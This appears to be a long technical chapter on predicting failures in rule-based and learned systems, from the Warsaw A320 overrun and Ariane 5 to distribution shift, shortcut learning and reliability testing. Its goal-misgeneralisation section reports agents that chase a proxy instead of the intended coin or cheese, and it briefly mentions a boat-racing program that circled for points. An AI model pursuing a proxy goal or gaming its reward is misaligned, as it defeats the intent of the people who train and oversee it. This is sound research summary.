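Two different tests can depend on the same assumption. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. The aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous if they deploy at the wrong time in flight, so the software allowed them only when its tests indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

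The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions for deploying the reversers and spoilers. The reversers required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear to compress the shock absorbers. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears. The crew could not override these conditions.

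Before landing, the crew heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than usual as a precaution. The tailwind was also well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the system did not register the left gear as down until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers started to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, took effect about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots and a passenger died.

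Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes, which left only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each, so braking would have been delayed by about four seconds even if the aircraft had touched down level. The wheel-speed test did not help, because the tyres slid on the water and did not spin up. Both tests therefore depended on a landed aircraft pressing firmly on the runway and on the runway gripping its tyres.

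The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the braking design and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. Leyman calculates that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 metres if the braking delay alone had been removed, and in 2,700 if the excess airspeed alone had been reduced. Either change would have been just enough, so he declines to name a single cause. But he had to estimate some of the aircraft's characteristics, and margins of 55 and 100 metres are too small to be sure that either change would have prevented the accident.

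Leyman's most useful figure for a reviewer is 23 knots above the normal approach speed, the point at which the braking logic stopped working properly. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's manual allowed only 15. At Warsaw, the aircraft reached 29 knots above the normal speed. The Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which could have helped in that accident but would also have made it easier for a mistaken pilot to deploy the reversers in the air.

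### A procedure for reviewing assumptions

These cases suggest a four-step review:

1. Write each assumption as a range that someone can check. "There is a large margin of safety" is too vague. "The horizontal bias stays between −32,768 and 32,767 while alignment is running" is specific enough.
2. Trace the range to its source, such as a measurement, a physical law or an older system.
3. Check it again whenever the code, the setting or the users' instructions change.
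4. Run the real system on data from the new setting, including the parts that nobody suspects.

For Ariane 5, the first three steps would have produced entries like these:

| Assumption | Source | On Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The horizontal bias fits in a 16-bit integer | Ariane 4's trajectory | False within 37 seconds of engine ignition |
| Alignment must continue for 50 seconds after flight mode begins | Ariane 4's countdown | Unnecessary |
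| An exception means that one unit has broken | The programme's focus on random hardware faults | False, since both units were healthy |

The first entry would have led engineers to compare Ariane 4's trajectory with Ariane 5's, and they would probably have found the overflow. But they would first have had to reverse the agreement to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification.

The fourth step would have worked even if nobody had suspected the horizontal bias. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure, and simulations with the actual trajectory later reproduced it. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to simulate their output instead, so those simulations never ran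 the faulty conversion. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists repairs including turning off alignment after lift-off, preventing the processor from shutting down, and testing the unit's electronics on real trajectories.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue in *Design by Contract* that reused software should state its constraints in the code. They write that the 16-bit limit appeared only in an obscure part of a mission document. Meyer also acknowledged that once people know about a bug, they can usually think of many methods that could have found it. The same caution applies to reviewing assumptions, because a large project has thousands of them and it is easy to pick out the important one after an accident. Reviewers with limited time could start with assumptions that came from an older system and those that, if wrong, would disable a device and its backup together.

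Testing with real data depends less on choosing the right assumption, but it covers only the conditions in the data. Recordings of ordinary landings would probably not have revealed the problem at Warsaw. To find it, testers would have had to think of combining a fast touchdown on one wheel with a flooded runway.

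## Finding where a learned system will fail

Reviewers can read the assumptions in a written rule if they know where to look. A learned system also depends on assumptions, such as that cows stand on grass, but these are encoded in millions of unlabeled, fitted numbers. To predict where the system will fail, builders have to compare its training data with the conditions it will operate in. They also need to know how training can produce a system that gives right answers for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

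### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 1% of day images and 20% of night images. Its builders test it on 1,000 images with the same mix as the training data, 950 taken by day and 50 at night. They can expect 9.5 errors on the day images and 10 on the night images, an error rate of 1.95%. If a taxi company then uses the detector in a service where half the images are taken at night, the expected error rate rises to 10.5%.

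The builders could have predicted this from the old test images if they had known the new mix. They would give each image a weight, equal to how common its kind will be in use divided by how common it was in the data:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

A day image gets a weight of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53, and a night image gets 0.50/0.05 = 10. The day errors then count as 5 and the night errors as 100, for a total of 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. This method, called importance weighting, assumes covariate shift, so the right answer for a given image must stay the same.

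Builders can also use the weights during training, so that an error on a night image counts 19 times as much as one on a day image. Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with plenty of data, these weights are the best choice if the model is too simple to fit the true pattern everywhere. The best straight-line fit to a curve, for example, depends on which part of the curve matters most. If the model can fit the whole curve, unweighted training is best. Large neural networks are closer to this second case, so weighting their training probably achieves less than the straight-line example suggests.

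Weighting also makes the data go less far. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The 1,000 weighted images provide roughly as much information as 190 images from the new mix. The 10.5% prediction depends mostly on 50 night images. If chance had produced 6 or 14 errors among them instead of 10, the builders would have predicted 6.5% or 14.5%.

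Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that considering more features can never raise the underlying effective sample size, which often falls quickly. Suppose wet roads also go from 5% to 50% of images, independently of darkness. The effective sample size of the 1,000 images is then about 36, and a third change of the same size would reduce it to about 7. They recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. This is sensible as long as the builders keep every feature that affects the answer.

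Weighting fails if the training data has no night images, because the formula would divide by zero and there would be no night image to give a larger weight to. Builders can check for such gaps only in conditions they have thought to label. They may miss, for instance, that a collection with plenty of night images and plenty of fog images has none of fog at night.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

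Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a more general limit on how much worse a classifier can do when conditions change. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. Take a classifier *h* that answers yes or no and comes from a set *H* of possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, its target error satisfies

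ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[ (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ] + λ

The terms on the right have these meanings:

- ε_S(h) is the error in the source conditions, which is 1.95% for the pedestrian detector.
- d̂(U_S, U_T) is the divergence between a sample of source inputs and a sample of target inputs, neither of which needs labels. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between how often the pair disagrees on one sample and on the other. Night images go from 5% to 50%, so if two classifiers disagree on exactly the night images, half the divergence is 45%.
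- The square root allows for unlucky samples. Each sample holds m′ inputs, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set *H* is.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in *H* could achieve. If one of them errs on only 1% of images in both conditions, λ is at most 2%.

Even with unlimited samples, the bound on the pedestrian detector's error is 1.95 + 45 + 2, or about 49%, although the actual error is 10.5%. With samples of 10,000 images and 95% certainty, the square-root term adds another 57 percentage points, even for a very simple set of classifiers with *d* = 10. The bound is too loose to justify approving a car and is more useful as a guide to what builders should measure.

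They can estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source images from target images. If the new classifier does no better than guessing, the two sets look alike, at least to classifiers of that kind. Estimating λ is harder because it requires the right answers for some target images.

Without them, a low divergence can be misleading. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a case like a street where odd-numbered houses get their post in the morning and even-numbered houses in the afternoon. A program has to choose one house number and predict "afternoon" below it and "morning" from there upwards. If it trains on the odd houses, it will predict "morning" for the whole street, which is right for every odd house and wrong for every even one. The divergence is tiny because both kinds of house are spread evenly along the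 street. The change also counts as covariate shift, because no house changes its delivery time. But λ is 100%, because the error rates on odd and even houses add up to 100% wherever the program puts the dividing point.

The same paper proves that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and either a small divergence or a small λ. It also describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the training data, where weighting greatly helps with one and seriously harms the other. Builders moving a system to new conditions should therefore label at least some examples from those conditions.

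### Shortcut features

The detector may do badly at night because it learned during training to rely on a feature that is missing at night. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had been sorting them by position. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

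Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there, which can look like medical skill. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 60% of scans from the first and 5% from the second. A program that labels every scan from the first "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy" will be right 77.5% of the time without using anything in the lungs. At a third hospital that uses the same token as the first, but where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, it will be wrong 90% of the time.

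Whether more data helps depends on why the shortcut works. A few pictures with the shapes in other places would show that position doesn't separate stars from moons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a harder case, a skin-lesion program that relied on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The marks carry real information, since the doctors may have known things that the picture does not show. The most accurate program for those pictures would therefore use the marks, however many pictures the builders collected. To prevent this, the builders would have to remove the marks or use pictures taken before the doctors made their judgement.

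### Equal test scores and different behaviour

If several solutions fit the training data, chance can determine which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently elsewhere.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies used the same data and code, differing only in the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. One copy could easily score 17% and another 22%, and their ordinary test scores barely predicted which would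 do better.

The fall in the average shows that pixelation is hard for this kind of model. The wider spread is evidence of underspecification, because only the seed differed.

In an example closer to real use, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test, and small samples give noisier scores. But a statistical test suggested that sample size did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy seemed to vary between copies for one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but with four tests, that could well be chance.

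An approval should therefore apply to one trained model, not to every model trained with the same data and code. If a supplier retrains the model, a reviewer needs to repeat the tests in unusual conditions, even if the overall score is unchanged.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Builders therefore can't rely on the confidence that many classifiers report with each answer to drop on such inputs.

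A program that separates cats from dogs by weight shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes the probability that an animal weighing *k* kilograms is a dog as

1 / (1 + e^(−(k − 10)/2))

A program trained to tell cats from dogs by weight gives a 12 kg animal a 73% probability of being a dog, and a 20 kg animal 99.3%. It gives a 500 kg horse practically 100%, because it can only answer "cat" or "dog" and the horse is much heavier than the cats. Its confidence measures how far an animal's weight is from the boundary between the two answers, not how similar the animal is to those in the training data.

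Many neural networks compute functions made of many linear pieces. Once an input is far enough from the training data, moving it farther away changes the network's scores linearly, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. This is one way high confidence can arise, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because an unfamiliar photograph may not be far enough from the training data to have this effect.

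Checking a model's confidence scores on familiar data does not show whether they will be reliable on unfamiliar data. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their retinal models and found that their calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the fifth. Builders therefore need another way to detect unfamiliar inputs, or at least need to check the confidence scores in conditions that the training data lacked.

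### Errors that compound

A driving system's mistakes change its later inputs, whereas a mistake about one X-ray does not change the next X-ray. When the system steers slightly too far to the left, the next image shows the road from a different position. If its training data came from good drivers, who rarely leave the middle of the lane, that image is a little unusual. The system is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its training data.

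Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how mistakes accumulate in systems that learn by copying an expert's actions. If such a system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the expert meets, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number would be only Tε, or 0.1.

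*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of where the square comes from, which assumes that the system gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it makes T − t + 1 steps wrong, including step *t* itself. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 wrong steps, which is about half the bound and nearly 50 times the 0.1 that a builder would expect from the error rate alone.

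*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that mistakes add at most uTε to the total cost, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If each mistake adds only one step's cost, *u* is 1 and the bound is 0.1. Here, though, ε is the error rate in the situations that the system itself gets into, which can be much higher than the rate in the expert's situations.

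Their remedy, DAgger, targets that second error rate. The system acts, the expert records the right action for each situation it reached, and the builders add these examples to the data and retrain the system. After several rounds, the data include the off-centre positions that good drivers avoid. The method did better than earlier ones in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, having an expert answer questions during training is no better than plain copying. For example, advice about a drone's next move is useless if it has already flown into a power line.

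Errors can also compound faster than T² when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, instead of a choice from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) includes a proof in which, for a specially constructed problem, a small difference between two paths grows on average by at least a sixteenth per step until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, a 1 mm difference would become about 43 cm after 100 steps if the ceiling were high enough. An ordinary car has some protection if its steering system keeps pulling it back towards the middle of the lane.

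### A transferred skill with the wrong goal

The boat-racing program that circled for points had a badly chosen reward. A system trained with the right reward can still pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learned system can keep its skills in a new situation while apparently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers trained a program, or agent, to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

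A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would hit the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean that the trained agent was sometimes trying to get the coin, or only that it was better at staying alive. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had to look at what the agent did near the coin, and it kept moving right past it.

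Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. The agent may be pursuing some goal, or it may be following a fixed pattern without one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first explanation fits better, so that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that these calculations quickly become impractical in larger environments.

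In CoinRun the problem was fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough. The problem was harder to reduce in a maze where the agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large region. Builders therefore can't assume that a little variation will always be enough, and they have to know which feature to vary.

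In another maze, the agent trained on yellow lines and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered.

Looking inside the agent may not show what its goal is either. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the reward estimates were highest just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times. A reviewer who examined only the reward estimates would have predicted that it would stop.

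### What scale and broad pretraining have changed

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues ran an early test of a larger image classifier, BiT, which had first learned from a much broader collection of images. They tested 30 versions of it alongside ResNet-50. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between versions in percentage points.

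| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

BiT did better than ResNet-50 in every row, and it dropped 31 points between ordinary and pixelated images, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. But on images with changed contrast, the BiT versions differed from each other more than the ResNet-50 versions did. The BiT versions all started from the same pretrained model, and they would probably have differed more if each had been pretrained separately.

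Experiments on language models from 2026 also show both progress and remaining gaps. In the car-wash question, the short distance can serve as a shortcut. People usually walk 50 metres, so a model that relies on distance is right until the errand requires the car. Wu and colleagues' tasks contain similar misleading cues, and even the best model often followed them. On Li and colleagues' paired questions, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as human raters, so current models can avoid many such shortcuts.

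In *EnigmaForge*, Claude Opus 5.5 was second-best at recovering the facts but far behind GPT-6 Astra at acting on them, which shows that a good score on one test does not guarantee good behaviour on another. These models come from different companies, so the result is not a test of underspecification. But a builder who chose a model by its score on the facts could have chosen badly for much the same reason as one who chose a ResNet-50 by its ordinary test score.

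Scale and broad pretraining have thus narrowed the problem considerably, mainly because fewer conditions are completely new to the model. They help less when a shortcut works almost everywhere in the training data, because more data of the same kind will reinforce it. They also make failures harder to predict in one respect. The builders of the pedestrian detector could count their night images, but a company that adapts a model trained on billions of web pages may not know how often a situation occurred in them. Without that frequency, it has no p_train(x) from which to calculate a weight. The 2026 tests used written questions and simulated tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about cars and robots, whose mistakes change their later inputs.

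### How learned and rule-based failures differ

Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that the designer of a conventional braking system decides how it will respond to its sensors before anyone tests it. Others can then read the code and check that the responses match the design. The designer of a learned system makes no such explicit decisions. Training sets parameters that determine the system's response to every input, but nobody has examined more than a tiny fraction of those responses.

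Rule-based failures tend to be abrupt. Ariane's software worked normally until one number passed 32,767, and then the whole unit shut down. Lohn found that the accuracy of learned models instead falls gradually as inputs become less like the training data, which can give builders warning. But accuracy is an average over many inputs. As it gets darker, the share of pedestrians a detector misses may rise smoothly, while each pedestrian is still either detected or missed. The CoinRun agent's running and jumping hardly declined, so a builder who monitored only those skills would have had no warning.

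Learned systems also make errors in familiar conditions, where a correct rule would make none. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need about 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the lowest aviation safety level, one failure in 1,000 hours. The calculation counts every wrong image as a failure of the whole system, which is too strict for a car that sees the same pedestrian in dozens of images. But it still shows that 99% accuracy on a test set is far below the reliability a safety-critical function needs.

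When a rule-based system fails, investigators can often find the code responsible, as they did with the unprotected conversion on Ariane. A learned system has no single line to correct. Its builders can add examples and retrain it, but this may also change how it behaves in conditions they didn't mean to affect.

The failures also look different to an operator. MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response" for a bacterium it had no rule for, whereas an ordinary image classifier gives one of its usual answers to any image, often with high confidence. Most failures of learned systems therefore resemble MYCIN's advice on cholera, where a wrong answer looked the same as a right one. An operator who supervises the pedestrian detector by day will see about 99 correct answers in every 100. When the service starts running at night, the screen will look the same, although one answer in five will be wrong.

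## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Designers who list situations, review their assumptions and search their data for gaps will still miss some things. They can't name what they missed, but they can use their test records to estimate how much they missed. A log of surprises gives an estimate of how often new kinds of surprise will occur, and a record without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Both results depend on assumptions that often fail for autonomous systems.

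### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose engineers test a driverless car and log every surprise, meaning an event that the car had no suitable response for. They then sort the log by kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

N₁ / N

where N is the number of surprises in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking.

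The estimate works because, if the log is shuffled, the last entry is new compared with the rest only if no other entry is of the same kind. If the log has 200 surprises and 120 kinds that appear once, the chance of this is 120/200 = 60%. If the log grows to 1,000 surprises with 150 kinds that appear once, the estimate falls to 15%.

When surprises are independent of each other, the typical error is at most about 1/√N, which is 7 percentage points for 200 surprises and 3 for 1,000. The method neither requires nor provides an estimate of how many kinds of surprise exist. The remaining 15% could come from 200 undiscovered kinds or from 20,000 much rarer ones.

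Multiplying this estimate by the rate of surprises gives the rate at which new kinds appear. If the car meets one surprise every 10,000 miles and 15% are of a new kind, it meets a new kind about every 67,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would then find about 15 new kinds a week, some harmless and some dangerous.

### How categories change the answer

Even for the same car on the same roads, the estimate depends heavily on what the engineers count as a kind of surprise. If they merge their categories, so that deer, dogs and escaped horses all become "animal on the road", perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, and the estimate falls from 15% to 2%. If they instead separate surprises by species, weather and time of day, perhaps 600 are unique, and the estimate rises to 60%.

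A sensible rule is to put two surprises in the same category if the same response would handle both. A deer and a large dog may both require braking, while a horse with a rider requires the car to pass slowly and leave plenty of room. The rule is harder to apply to a learned system, because its builders may not know which differences affect its behaviour. For example, a detector might recognise brown horses but miss white ones.

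A company that wants a low estimate can get one by choosing broad categories. Engineers should therefore choose the categories before they count, and a reviewer can ask for estimates using several sets of categories.

### Koopman's long tail

Finding and fixing surprises helps only if the kinds already found would have caused a good share of future surprises. Koopman (2018), who researches self-driving car safety, illustrated this with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, and each car's kinds are equally common. Each car drives a billion test miles. The table adds the Good-Turing estimate to his figures.

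| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | All, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all once |
| Good-Turing estimate | Almost 0% | About 99% |
| Result of fixing every kind found | Surprises nearly disappear | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

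The two cars have the same failure rate during the test, but the Good-Turing estimate shows which one is worth repairing. To double the distance between surprises, the second car's engineers would have to find half the kinds of surprise, which would take about 69 billion miles of driving.

Koopman's summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure. Real surprises are not all equally common, so early repairs usually help more than his second example suggests, and later ones help less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the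 estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

### The rule of three and 275 million miles

The Good-Turing estimate says nothing useful about a test with no surprises. For a clean record, engineers can use the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

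(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a hospital robot makes 300 deliveries without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 1% per delivery. The true rate could be zero or 0.9%, and 300 deliveries are too few to tell which.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a developer needs

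3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles.

This would show only that the cars were no worse than the human average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' death rate were actually 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test using injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test-driving before release, and that safer cars take longer to measure because they produce fewer deaths and injuries to count.

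Developers can reduce the mileage required by using other evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a cautious Bayesian method that combines prior confidence in the car with the results on the road. In one example, it requires 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that this reduction depends on already having fairly high confidence in the car. Developers then have to justify that confidence with design reviews and simulations, and a reviewer has to decide whether this evidence can replace the other 206 million miles.

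### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Critical aircraft systems must meet a much stricter requirement, often less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe very rare failures in testing. If a system may fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion, it must run for an average of at least 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years.

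Testing can still take too long when engineers extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

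Expected test time is shorter for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it does not benefit from this reduction. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

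Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer should expect who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. The system may be excellent, but 1,000 hours of testing can provide little evidence of how it will perform over a million.

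They then considered other sources of confidence. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, because its behaviour changes fairly smoothly with load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so it usually has no equivalent of extra weight. A good development method also helps less than people might expect. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next will succeed, or about 92%, which is far short of what an aircraft needs.

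Backups written by separate teams improve reliability, but engineers can't multiply the two failure rates to find how often both will fail. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that measuring how often the versions fail together would again require an impractical amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had moved from the length of the test to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They still thought that some requirements could not be shown to be met before the software was used. But they rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because the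 evidence available for a simple shutdown system is very different from the evidence available for a national air traffic network.

### What the bounds assume

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that future conditions will resemble those in the test. Suppose the hospital robot makes 3,000 deliveries without a collision, 2,900 on dry floors and 100 on wet ones. The upper bound on its collision rate is 0.1% overall but 3% on wet floors. If it moves to a building where half the floors are wet, a collision rate of 1.5% would still be consistent with these results. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Importance weighting can now help, but only for conditions that the test included.

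The bounds also assume that the system stays the same. If a fleet drives 20 million miles without a death between software updates, the rule of three gives an upper bound for each version of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average. Restarting the count after every update may be too strict, since most of the program is usually unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore calls for some road testing of each version.

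Finally, the trials have to be independent. If the robot's 300 deliveries are 30 journeys repeated ten times each in identical conditions, they provide about as much information as 30 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a Bayesian method for tests that may be related. It finds that failures in quick succession increase the further testing needed to regain confidence.

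Related events can also make a log look more complete than it is. In the log with 200 surprises, 120 are the only one of their kind, so the Good-Turing estimate is 60%. If a storm adds 100 reports of fallen branches, the estimate drops to 40%, although the engineers have learned about only one more kind of surprise.

### Waymo's record

The pessimistic calculations mostly concern what developers can show before release. A large fleet in service produces much more evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has analysed the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table compares the crashes expected at the human rate with those Waymo had. The totals come from Waymo's published rates and differences.

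| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with an injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| With an injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With an injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall result, because random variation in a count of 180 is roughly 26 either way, far less than the gap of 841. Waymo also drove well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, and its reduction was much larger.

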